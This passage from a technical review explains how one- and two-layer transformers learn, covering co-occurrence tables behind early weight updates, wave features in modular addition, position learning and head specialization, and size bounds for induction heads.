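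The model has no MLP. Every token has its own dimension, so, like $Z$ and $Y$, the weight matrices are tables with one row and one column per token. Each layer has a query-key table, a value table and a list of attention bonuses that depend on the distance between two tokens. A single output table $W_O$ follows the last layer.

### Three tables of statistics

The first table records which token follows which:

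$$B_{ij} = P(i)\Big(P(j \mid i) - \tfrac1M\Big),$$

where $P(i)$ is token $i$'s share of the corpus and $P(j \mid i)$ is the chance that $j$ comes directly after it. The initial push on the output scores in the previous section has the same form. Here it concerns the current token, which reaches the output through the residual connection.

The second table, $S = B^\top B$, records which tokens are interchangeable, in the sense that they tend to follow the same tokens. Without the small $1/M$ corrections, its entries are

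$$S_{ij} \approx P(i)\,P(j) \sum_k P_{\text{prev}}(k \mid i)\, P_{\text{prev}}(k \mid j),$$

where $P_{\text{prev}}(k \mid i)$ is the share of $i$'s occurrences that come directly after $k$. Suppose "happy" and "sad" each make up 0.1% of the text and follow "was" half the time and "felt" the other half. The sum is then 0.5 and the entry is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A frequent word can score higher with much less in common. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and its sum with "happy" is only 0.02, the entry is $10^{-6}$.

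The third table records which tokens appear in a token's context. With $T$ for the sequence length,

$$C_{ij} = \frac1T \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac1k \sum_{m=1}^{k} P(x_{k+1} = i,\; x_m = j) \;-\; \mu_j.$$

The double sum is how often $i$ comes next, multiplied by the average share of $j$ in the text before $i$. The constant $\mu_j$ makes each column sum to zero. Snell and colleagues' co-occurrence table for translation contains much the same quantity.

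Im and colleagues computed the tables for TinyStories. They picked the examples below from the 30 highest-scoring tokens in each case, so the examples illustrate the tables but do not test them.

| Relation | Token | Associated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comes directly after it | red | ball, car, dress, balloon, truck |
| Interchangeable with it | happy | sad, excited, scared, proud, angry |
| Interchangeable with it | wanted | saw, had, asked, went, loved |
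| Appears before it | fish | pond, lake, water, sea, boat |
| Appears before it | birds | tree, park, nest, sky |

Interchangeable words need not mean the same thing. "Happy" and "sad" are opposites, but they fit into the same sentences.

### From statistics to weights

The first training step from zero changes only the output table, which becomes a multiple of $B$. The model therefore begins by predicting from the current token alone.

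In the second step, the value table starts to change. Its gradient multiplies the average of the context by the prediction error, which gives $C^\top$, and then by the output table, which gives $B^\top$. The value table is therefore a multiple of $C^\top B^\top$. A contextual token acts on the next-token scores through the value table and then the output table, so its effect is a multiple of

$$C^\top B^\top B = C^\top S.$$

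This product acts as $Y$. Training $Y$ directly would give $C^\top$ alone at the first step, and "pond" would raise the score of "fish" because "fish" often comes later in texts with "pond". The extra factor $S$ appears because contextual tokens reach the prediction through the same output table as the current token. It spreads some of the increase to words that can appear in the same place as "fish", and to frequent words in general.

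The query-key table starts to change in the third step, toward a table $Q$ that one can build as follows:

1. At each position $t$ in the training text, take every token $x_j$ up to that point and look up how strongly $C^\top S$ favours the actual next token over the average candidate. Call this $g_j$.
2. Subtract the average of these scores over the context and divide by $t$.
3. Add the result to the entry for the current token $x_t$ and the earlier token $x_j$.
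4. Average over all positions and texts.

This is the update rule for attention logits from the start of the report, with even attention $b_j = 1/t$. The distance bonuses come from the same centred scores, summed by distance instead of by token pair. The formulas are the same for every layer, so all layers learn the same associations at first.

### How fast each part grows

After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the theorem gives

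$$W_O \approx s\eta\, B, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, C^\top B^\top, \qquad W \approx \Big(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\Big)\eta^4\, Q,$$

where $V$ is the value table and $W$ the query-key table. For many steps, the multipliers are roughly $s\eta$, $(s\eta)^2/2$ and $(s\eta)^4/8$. The value gradient contains the output table, so it grows in proportion to $s\eta$. The attention gradient contains both tables and grows like $(s\eta)^3/2$, which adds up to a fourth power. Attention therefore lags further behind than in the two-table model, where the logits grow like $t^2$.

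The theorem covers at most

$$s \le \frac1\eta \min\Big(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\, \frac{1}{12L}\Big)$$

steps for $L$ layers. For $T = 200$, three layers and a rate of 0.005, that is five steps. The table shows the multipliers at that point and the theorem's bounds on the error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries.

| Weights | Statistic | Multiplier | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
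| Output | $B$ | 0.025 | 0.0019 |
| Value | $C^\top B^\top$ | 0.00025 | 0.00019 |
| Attention | $Q$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

### What the proof establishes

The error bound for the attention weights is about 1,160 times the largest possible value of the leading term. The definitions imply that the size of $Q$, measured in the same way, is at most 1, so the leading term is at most $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$. Attention weights of zero, or weights with the opposite sign, would therefore also satisfy the theorem.

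For random starting weights, the theorem requires a learning rate of at least $1/T$, and the bound is then at least 1,160 times the largest possible leading term for every admissible number of steps. The version for weights that start at exactly zero has no such requirement, but its bound is smaller than the leading term only if $s\eta$ is below $1/(104\,T)$, or about 0.00005 for $T = 200$. A single step at a learning rate of 0.005 gives $s\eta = 0.005$, about a hundred times that limit.

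After five steps, the bounds on the other weights are also too wide for ordinary text. The squared size of $B$ is at most the chance that two randomly drawn pairs of neighbouring words are identical. The leading term for the output weights exceeds its error bound only if this chance is above 0.56%, which seems unlikely for ordinary text. For the value weights, it would have to be above 56%.

The appendix has much tighter bounds for the first steps of a one-layer model that starts at exactly zero. After one step, the output table equals $\eta B$. After two steps, with a vocabulary of 3,000, the output table is within about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of its formula and the value table is within about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ of its own. The proof therefore identifies the statistics behind the first updates of these two tables. Only measurements can provide evidence that the attention weights follow $Q$,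 or that any of the formulas hold beyond these first steps.

The bounds are probably too pessimistic, because the proof allows for sequences in which every position holds the same token. The required starting weights are also unrealistic. In the example, the random entries would need a standard deviation of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ or less.

### The test on TinyStories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on stories that use only the 3,000 most common words in TinyStories. The training set had 65,536 sequences of 200 tokens. With batches of 2,048 sequences, 100 epochs took 3,200 steps. They compared each weight matrix with its formula by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction.

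At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for all the weights. At 0.05, all similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. After those 100 epochs, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. The researchers also removed each matrix's component in the direction given by its formula, one matrix at a time, and measured the loss again.

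| Weights | Lowest similarity at rate 0.005 | Increase in loss after removal, at rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9985 | 2.94 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.84 to 1.18 |
| Attention | 0.9995 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

This is strong evidence that the formulas give the right direction for hundreds of times as many steps as the theorem covers. A similarity of 0.7 between two tables with nine million entries is too high to be a coincidence. The near-perfect match at the lower rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because under gradient flow those 100 epochs correspond to only the first ten at the higher rate.

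Cosine similarity also does not measure size, so the test does not check the predicted growth rates. It depends mostly on the largest entries, which tend to belong to frequent words, so the match could be much worse for rare words. The experiment confirms what attention learns first, but the part of the attention weights that the theory explains had hardly affected the model's predictions at that point.

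(A later section covers the comparison with the language model Pythia-1.4B.)

### Words grouped by topic

The context table links "fish" with "pond", two words from the same topic. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) studied such groupings on artificial documents. Each topic has $v$ words of its own, and each document mixes words from a few topics. A one-layer transformer has to restore hidden words in these documents.

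One theorem assumes that attention stays uniform and only the embeddings are trained. At the optimum, the inner product of two embeddings is larger on average within a topic than between topics. The difference is 0.116 with the masking rates from the experiments and ten words per topic. However, the average within a topic includes each word's product with itself, so the theorem would also hold if each embedding were similar only to itself. Some of the trained models came close to this.

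A second theorem covers the case where the embeddings are fixed and the value matrix is trained with attention spread evenly across tokens. With a very small penalty on large weights, there is a unique optimal value matrix. In that matrix, all pairs of words within a topic have the same value, which is higher than the value for pairs from different topics.

A third theorem keeps this value matrix fixed and shows that the best attention weights favour words from the query token's own topic. This helps because a hidden position sometimes still shows its original word, whose topic narrows down the answer. For a document with $\tau$ topics, same-topic words should get at least about $0.58\,(\tau - 1)$ times as much attention as others. The query token's topic then receives at least roughly a third of all attention, however many topics the document mixes. The proof holds only in the limit of many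 topics, and its upper limit on this ratio is thousands of times the number of topics, so it gives little information about the exact strength of the preference.

In five pretrained models, including BERT, Li and colleagues compared only pairs of different words, which excludes the trivial solution. The cosine similarity of embeddings was 1.1 to 7.7 times as high within a topic as between topics, and attention was 1.2 to 2.1 times as high. In a randomly initialised BERT, the ratios were 1.00. The researchers left out stop words and assigned each word to one topic, which makes the topics more distinct than they are in ordinary text.

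These theorems describe the best weights but not how training reaches them. For next-token prediction, the formulas of Im and colleagues describe the start of training. On topic data, whether one word tends to follow another depends only on whether they share a topic. The tables $B$, $S$ and $C$ are then all multiples of the same matrix, whose entries are higher for pairs of words in the same topic, so the output and value weights group words by topic from their first updates.

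### Numbers as waves

Co-occurrence can't explain everything that embeddings learn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and four attention heads to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, so $100 + 50$ gives $37$. They trained the model on 30% of all pairs.

The trained embedding of a number $a$ was almost entirely a combination of $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ terms, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the model used only five frequencies ($k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$). Each frequency places the numbers on a circle, so adding a number modulo 113 becomes a rotation. For $k=1$, the number 100 would be at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. Adding these angles and subtracting a full turn gives 117.9°, the position of 37, which is $100 + 50$ modulo 113.

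Attention and the MLP compute $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ from the products of the input waves. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is then approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

over the five frequencies. Every term has its maximum at the correct answer. With a single frequency of $k=1$, the neighbouring answer would reach 0.998 of the maximum. With the five frequencies and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

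This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The model memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs and built up the waves over the next 8,000. It started to answer new pairs correctly only after that, as weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero) removed the memorised part.

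### Why training finds waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained model computes, but not why gradient descent leads to that computation. Recent papers derive the waves from the training dynamics, but for two-layer networks without attention.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. The method comes from *Probability Signature* (2025), which related the embeddings of language models to data statistics. For one hidden node, let $u_a$ and $v_b$ be the weights for the two input numbers and $w_c$ the weight for answer $c$. With $p$ numbers, small weights and all pairs in the training set, gradient flow is approximately

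$$\frac{du_a}{dt} = \kappa\Big(\frac1p \sum_b v_b\, w_{a+b} - \bar v\, \bar w\Big) - \lambda u_a,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant, bars denote averages, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $a+b$ is modulo $p$. The equations for $v$ and $w$ are similar. The data enter only through the shift from $b$ to $a+b$. The patterns that such a shift leaves unchanged, apart from a constant factor, are the waves. In terms of waves, the equations separate, and each frequency grows on its own.

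If the three weights have equal strength $A$ at some frequency and their phases fit together, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa A^2 - \lambda A.$$

Growth speeds up as $A$ increases, so a small lead grows into a large one. Take $\kappa = 1$, no weight decay, and two frequencies with starting values of $A$ of 0.02 and 0.01. At time 49, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.0196, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 51 to 1. Weight decay adds a threshold for growth, so with $\lambda = 0.015$ the first frequency would still grow but the second would die out. The equation holds only while the weights are small, so it describes how a frequency comes to dominate but not its final size.

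He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result earlier in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They showed that frequencies compete within each node, and the one with the largest starting strength and the best-fitting phases wins. In their experiment with 23 numbers and 512 hidden nodes, each node settled on a single frequency, and together the nodes covered all 11 possible frequencies. Their analysis splits the weights into waves from the outset, whereas Wang and colleagues obtain the waves from the data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the process as saddle-to-saddle learning, in which the network learns one new wave after each saddle point.

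These results make it plausible that the waves in the transformer have the same origin, but they don't prove it, since they leave out attention and a separate embedding layer.

### Co-occurrence or the structure of the task

In modular addition, the tables $B$ and $C$ are flat if the training data contain all pairs, because every answer is then equally likely after the equals sign and equally likely whichever first number appears in the context. The formulas for TinyStories therefore predict no learning. Only the two numbers together carry information about the answer, and this information enters the gradient through products of a larger number of small weights.

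In ordinary addition, by contrast, larger numbers go with larger sums, so knowing one of the numbers already helps predict the sum. This fits the earlier finding of Yao and colleagues that number embeddings first form an ordered line. Taking the remainder modulo 113 removes this information and leaves only the rule to learn.

The formulas for text don't include the starting weights, so two models trained on the same stories should at first learn nearly the same tables. In modular addition, the task determines that the features are waves, but the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up using. Other tasks lead to other features. Wang and colleagues applied their method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and the trained network developed the features the method predicted.

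When a dataset is incomplete, the two kinds of feature compete. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the pairs and assigned random answers to a tenth of those. At first, the loss fell faster on the random answers than on the correct ones. In correct data, a given first number never occurs twice with the same answer, but random answers produce such repeats, and the network learns these early. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training pairs and failed on pairs it had not seen. With a decay of 0.0005, it learned the rule without memorising the random answers, but at 0.001 it failed to learn.

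## How attention learns positions and how several heads divide the work

A one-layer transformer without positions makes the same prediction after "dog bites man again" as after "man bites dog again", because the query token and the contextual tokens are the same and only their order differs. Most of the analyses so far have this limitation by design. To study how attention learns positions, researchers have mostly used random sequences in which the next token depends on tokens at particular positions.

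### When the current token is enough

In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on sequences of zeros and ones. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability $p$, and after a 1, it is 0 with probability $q$. The model had position information, an MLP and a residual connection.

The rule depends only on the current symbol, which the residual connection already provides. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the models learned the rule and made almost no use of attention, which contributed about 1% of the attention layer's output. The trained position vectors were the same at every position.

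The same model failed with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$. The correct probability of a 1 is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1, but the model always predicted 0.385, the overall frequency of ones. Its loss was therefore 0.666 instead of the best possible 0.619.

The cause is weight tying, a common practice in which the embeddings also serve as output vectors. Makkuva and colleagues proved that with tying and $p + q > 1$, the loss has a local minimum where the model ignores its input and predicts the overall token frequencies. Without tying, this minimum becomes a saddle point, and training got past it. In tied models with two or more layers, the loss also plateaued at this level, but the models then learned the rule.

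### Why shared embeddings favour repetition

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, reduced the tied model to two numbers, the size $r$ of the embedding and the strength $w$ of the MLP. Changing the current symbol from 0 to 1 then changes the score for a 1 by

$$r^2\,(1 + 2w|w|), \qquad \text{and the correct change is} \qquad \ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

The correct change is positive if $p + q < 1$, when symbols tend to repeat, and negative if $p + q > 1$, when they tend to alternate. It is 2.23 in the first example and −1.39 in the second. With a small $w$, the model's change is about $r^2$, which can't be negative, because a symbol's embedding always matches itself. On alternating data, the best nearby solution is to shrink $r$ to zero and ignore the input. To express alternation, the MLP has to reverse the sign, which requires $w < -0.707$.

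Whether training learns the rule depends on the starting weights. Gradient flow keeps the quantity $r^2 - w^2 - \mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|$ constant, so the weights stay on the curve where they start. On alternating data, every start with $w \ge 0$ leads to the local minimum. From $w = -0.1$, training learns the rule only if $r$ starts above 1.21, and from $w = -0.5$ only if it starts above 0.31. Standard starting weights are far smaller, so training almost always fails. On repeating data, small starting weights lead to the rule, and local minima exist only at $w < -0.707$.

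A large enough embedding together with a negative $w$ works for both kinds of data. When the researchers initialized the full model this way, with embedding entries of 0.5 and MLP matrices filled with 1 and −1, it learned the rule for $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$.

The exact boundaries hold only for the two-number model, which leaves out attention. Makkuva and colleagues proved that training still converges to a point with zero gradient when they add a simplified linear attention, but they could not determine which starting points lead to the rule. Simulations gave similar results.

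### One step further back

Attention is needed when the next symbol depends on the symbol before the current one. In *Attention with Markov*, transformers failed this task even with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$. They predicted the overall symbol frequencies instead, with or without weight tying and at every depth tested.

The transformers learned the rule when Makkuva and colleagues restricted attention to the most recent symbols. A one-layer model succeeded with a window of up to about 50 symbols but not with 100, and deeper models needed even shorter windows. This is likely because attention spread evenly over 100 symbols gives the relevant one only 1% of the weight, so the early training signal is weak.

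The failure probably happened because training was too short. In *Transformers on Markov data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024), transformers of fixed depth with one head per layer reached a low loss on such higher-order chains when trained for long enough. The paper notes that this contradicts earlier findings.

### A random walk on a circle

*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* proves that attention can learn to pick out one position. A walker moves among $K$ places on a circle, one step clockwise with probability $p$ and one step counterclockwise otherwise. The model sees the places visited so far and predicts the next one. The query carries only a position vector, so the model can get the walker's latest place only through attention.

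The model has one value matrix, one merged query-key matrix, orthogonal position vectors and no MLP. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent uses exact averages over all walks. For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, more than four places and a long enough sequence, the model reaches the best possible accuracy after a constant number of gradient steps. That accuracy is $\max(p, 1-p)$, because the walker chooses each step at random. Nearly all attention goes to the latest place, and the value matrix approaches a multiple of the walk's true transition matrix.

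The output side again learns first. In the first step, attention is spread evenly, and the value matrix learns which places tend to occur in walks that end at a given place. Its largest entries are already correct. In the second step, attention shifts to the latest position, the only one that is always a single step away from the answer. From then on, the updates to attention and the value matrix reinforce each other.

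The proof fails for $p = 1$ or $p = 0$, where the walker always moves in the same direction, so the next place is certain. If the walk so far consists of complete laps, every place appears equally often, and the average of the context is the same whatever comes next. Training then gives the value matrix equal entries, attention stays even, and accuracy stays at $1/K$ for any loss function and learning rate. In an experiment with six places and 96 earlier positions, or 16 laps, accuracy was about 17%. Snell and colleagues' permutations were hard to learn for the same reason.

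This failure depends on an exact tie, however. With 97 earlier positions, the latest place would appear once more than the others, and a single step on the value matrix would be enough to predict correctly. Random starting weights also break the tie, but learning can still be slow. When these weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the model learned the walk with $p=0.5$ in about 400 steps but had not mastered the one with $p=1$ after 1,000.

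The same contrast appeared in two small question-answering tasks. When the model had to name the more frequent fruit in a list of apples and oranges, it approached 100% accuracy within 100 steps. When it had to name the preferred fruit after "I prefer an apple to an orange" or the same sentence with the fruits swapped, accuracy stayed around 50%. Both versions contain the same words, so the average doesn't indicate which fruit is preferred.

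### Several position patterns, one after another

In these tasks, one position is enough. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* uses a task that needs several groups of positions at once. The next token $x_t$ is drawn from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{h} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Each group $I(k)$ is a set of distances back from the next token. The tokens at those distances are averaged with weights $\alpha_i$, and the matrix $A_k$ turns the average into scores. A larger matrix makes its group more important. The main experiment had three groups, covering distances 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, in decreasing order of importance. One layer with three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group.

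The trained transformers reached this solution, but by a detour:

| Training step | What the three heads attend to |
|---|---|
| 0 | All positions evenly |
| 60 | All three mostly to the most important group |
| 300 | Two to the most important group, one to the next |
| 1,000 | One group each |

The paper calls the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative. The predictions changed in the same order, first resembling those of a model limited to the previous four tokens, then eight, then twelve. Each stage therefore adds both an attention pattern and the output weights that use it.

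The order depends on importance rather than distance, since reversing the ranking produced the same stages. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned one at random first, then the other two together.

### A proof for a simplified task

To explain the stages, the researchers turned the task into a regression problem. Tokens are independent, each group contains a single position, and the output is a sum of matrices applied to the tokens at these positions. Each head $k$ has a value matrix $V_k$ and a list of attention weights $s_k$ that depends only on position. Apart from noise, the loss is

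$$\frac12\Big\| \sum_k A_k \otimes e_{k} - \sum_k V_k \otimes s_k \Big\|^2,$$

where $e_k$ is a list with a 1 at the position of pattern $k$, and $\otimes$ combines a matrix with a list by placing a copy of the matrix at each position, scaled by that position's entry. Training therefore has to split one large table into separate patterns. The proof also assumes that the matrices $A_k$ are orthogonal to each other and differ in size.

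If all heads start identical, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Together they act like one head, which can represent only one pattern fully. Theorem 1 shows that they all converge to the strongest pattern if the initialization doesn't favour another, with each of the $h$ heads supplying $1/h$ of the required value matrix. For three patterns of size 3, 2 and 1, the loss above the noise falls from 7 to 2.5 and stays there. In the transformer experiments, heads that started identical also learned only one pattern.

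Small differences between heads grow at most exponentially. If the differences start at size $\varepsilon$, the heads stay close for at least a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. This fits the experiments, where smaller starting weights delayed the later stages.

Once the heads have learned the strongest pattern, the remaining error comes from the other patterns, so switching a head to one of them reduces the error. At first that head still attends mostly to its old position, but its value matrix is already changing to fit the new pattern. This adds an unwanted term to the output, which the heads that stay on the old pattern cancel by learning its negative. The correction fades as the switching head's attention moves away from the old position. The same cancellation appeared in a small transformer trained on the original task.

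Theorem 4 proves that the departing head ends up with the second pattern, which brings the loss down to 0.5 in the example. But the theorem assumes that the other heads adjust instantly, and that the departing head has already moved slightly in a useful direction and never returns to the old position. The stages thus have separate proofs, and no theorem covers a whole training run.

### Less data, fewer stages

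The size of the training set determines how many stages the model completes before its validation loss stops improving. With less data, the best checkpoint resembles a model given only the more important groups. With 600 training examples, attention concentrated on the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, and this persisted after the model began to overfit.

Stopping training early therefore limits how far back the model attends. This could help when training data is scarce, because a model that ignores a weak pattern can't fit the noise in it. The paper suggests this benefit but does not prove it.

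### Heads that search by content

Heads can also divide up kinds of signal instead of positions. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies sequences in which one relevant token, at a random position, contains a signal plus noise, and all other tokens are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions that are the same in every sequence, though the mixture changes. The model has to output the relevant token.

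Each head $h$ has one trainable vector $k_h$, and a token's attention logit is the product of the token and that vector. The value matrix is fixed, and the model averages the heads' outputs with equal weights. When the token dimension $D$ is very large, the course of training depends on only a few numbers, mainly the overlap of each head with each hidden direction. Sagitova and colleagues derived closed equations for these numbers, and the solutions closely matched simulations with $D = 10{,}000$.

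Training again begins with all heads aligning with the average signal, which takes a time independent of $D$. The heads start to differ only after a time of order $\ln D$, because their overlaps with the other directions start out tiny and have to grow exponentially. In the simulation, these times were about 1 and 10. If the average signal is zero, the early phase does not occur.

The heads then learn the remaining directions in decreasing order of how much the signal varies along them. They learn directions with equal variation together. The start of this process follows from a calculation of the loss's curvature, while numerical solutions and a heuristic argument support the later order. With ordinary softmax, a head does not specialize in a single direction. For example, with three directions and eight heads, each head learned one of the eight combinations of plus and minus signs for the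 three directions.

### What normalisation changes

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to that head. Suppose one head responds to a signal and another to its opposite, and the sequence has one relevant token and four noise tokens. The relevant token gets a logit of 5 from the first head and −5 from the second, and the noise tokens get 0 from both. The first head puts 97% of its attention on the relevant token, but the second puts almost all of its attention on noise.

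Sagitova and colleagues compared softmax with two alternatives. Softmax-1 adds a constant to each head's denominator, so a head with only low logits contributes little. Bayes-softmax divides all heads' exponentials by one shared total, so a head with high logits outweighs the rest. The table shows the combined weights in the example. For softmax-1, the constant is $e^3$ and the outputs are scaled up by 2.

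| Normalisation | Weight on the relevant token | Total weight on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Softmax-1 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If signals can point in opposite directions like this, softmax's error stays above a positive constant however the heads are trained. Giving each head a fixed output weight does not help, because the head that should output nothing changes from sequence to sequence. With softmax-1, the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger. Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error at any signal strength if the model has one head for each possible signal, and training found this solution in simulations.

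When one part of the signal is constant, all heads can point in roughly the right direction, and softmax does about as well as softmax-1. The advantage of the alternatives to softmax also depends on the model having no trainable value matrices, since in real models these can separate relevant tokens from noise. On images of handwritten digits, where the signal was a digit, softmax heads still learned blends of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digits.

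### More than different starting values

In the position task, the three heads learn different patterns because they share one prediction error. Theorem 1 implies that if they trained separately from nearly even attention, all three would learn only the strongest pattern. Tian and colleagues suggested that heads come to differ because each starts from different initial logits, but in this task that alone would not be enough.

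Starting values still matter, mainly because they influence which head diverges from the others first and how long the heads stay similar. The data determine which pattern the heads learn next. Starting values mattered more in the copying task of Snell and colleagues, where co-occurrence gave no signal to guide learning.

The theories disagree about how the heads finally divide the work. The position model predicts one pattern per head, while the content model with softmax predicts blends. A head in a trained language model, such as Pythia (covered in the later section on tests), may therefore have specialised without having a single recognisable function.

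## What a single layer cannot learn

Most of the tasks so far depend on which tokens are in the context or where they are. In real text, pairs of neighbouring tokens can also help predict the next one. After "Mrs Dalby waved. Mrs", the next word is probably "Dalby", even if that name never occurred in the training data.

An induction head is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs, but not in one-layer models.

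### Why the second step needs the first

Leaving out the full stop, the example has four tokens.

| Position | Token | Mark added by the first layer | Matches the query "Mrs" in the second layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dalby | comes after "Mrs" | yes |
| 3 | waved | comes after "Dalby" | no |
| 4 | Mrs (query) | comes after "waved" | no |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity into the current position's vector. In the second layer, the query vector for the last "Mrs" matches any position whose vector shows that the previous token was "Mrs". The second-layer head therefore attends to position 2 and raises the score of the token there.

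In "Mrs Dalby met Dr Osei. Mrs", the next word should be "Dalby", but without the first layer, nothing connects "Dalby" with the last "Mrs". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason why the task needs two layers. In "Dr Dalby met Mrs Osei. Mrs", the right answer is "Osei". But in a single layer, each name has the same attention logit in both sentences, because a logit depends only on the two tokens and their positions. A one-layer model can make both names more likely because both have appeared, but it can't use these logits to tell which one followed "Mrs". Attending to the earlier "Mrs" doesn't help either, since its embedding contains nothing about the name after it.

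### How large one layer would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this obstacle into a bound on size. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits per number solves the task for all sequences of length $n$, then

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her $i$-th bit. Since Bob could need any of the bits, each of the $2^k$ possible strings requires a different message, so the message must have at least $k$ bits.

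A transformer that solves the induction task would let them play this game. They build a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants and zeros in front of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

$$0\;1\;\;0\;0\;\;?\;1\;\;0\;1\;\;?$$

The token that followed the earlier question mark is Bob's answer.

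To compute the last output, Bob needs the attention-weighted average over all positions. Its numerator and denominator are sums over positions, so Alice can add up the terms from her half. The query is always a question mark, so she doesn't need to know Bob's number. For each head, she sends the attention-weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of her sum of exponentials. Her message takes at most $Chmp$ bits in total, and $Chmp$ must be at least $k = (n-1)/2$.

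Bob can do all the later computation himself, so an MLP after attention doesn't get around the bound, no matter how large it is.

If the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens, two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar size limit for another task, checking whether brackets are correctly nested. For induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of just one, earlier constructions used three layers with one head each, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) showed that two layers are enough.

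### What the bound leaves open

The theorem still allows a large one-layer model to do the search. Suppose the embedding has one entry for each position, each token is stored in the entry for its position, and attention is spread evenly across the sequence. The attention output then contains the whole sequence, and a sufficiently powerful output function can search it. This construction uses one head, $n$ dimensions and about $\log n$ bits, so the model's size is close to the bound.

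The bound is also weak for short contexts. For a layer with 12 heads, 64 output dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, Alice would send 780 numbers. The proof rounds each to at least 48 bits, for a total of at least 37,440 bits, so the argument excludes this layer only for sequences longer than about 75,000 tokens. If Alice's symbols come from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each carries 15.6 bits and the limit drops to about 4,800 tokens. The theorem therefore cannot explain why such a layer fails to learn the task at 1,000 tokens. The large model in the previous paragraph would also need an output function that performs the whole computation, and it is doubtful that training would find one.

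One-layer models can also do more than apply a list of skip-trigrams. Suppose a review ends in "very good", "not good", "very bad" or "not bad", followed by a colon, and the next token is "liked" or "disliked". In a list of skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds a fixed amount to the score for "liked". For the predictions to be right, the two words' amounts must have a positive sum for "very good" and "not bad", and a negative sum for "very bad" and "not good". This is impossible, because the first two sums and the last two have the same total, which is the sum of the amounts for all four words.

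A single attention layer with two heads can solve the problem because contextual tokens compete for attention. In the first head, "not" has a logit of 5, "good" and "bad" have 0, and "very" has −5. The head adds its attention on "good" to the score for "liked" and subtracts its attention on "bad". Attention on "very" or "not" doesn't change the score. After "very good", the head puts 99.3% of its attention on "good", but after "not good" only 0.7%, because "not" takes the rest. The second head swaps the logits of "very" and "not" and reverses the effects of "good" and "bad". The two heads together give "liked" a score of 0.99 after "very good" and −0.99 after "not good".

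### How the two-layer circuit forms

Bietti and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on an induction task but, according to Sanford and colleagues, found one-layer transformers difficult to train on it. Some bigram statistics in the task's data hold in every sequence, much as "of" often follows "because". Others hold in only one sequence, like "Dalby" after "Mrs". The two-layer model learned the global bigrams quickly and developed the induction head more slowly.

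They interpret the weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors:

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top.$$

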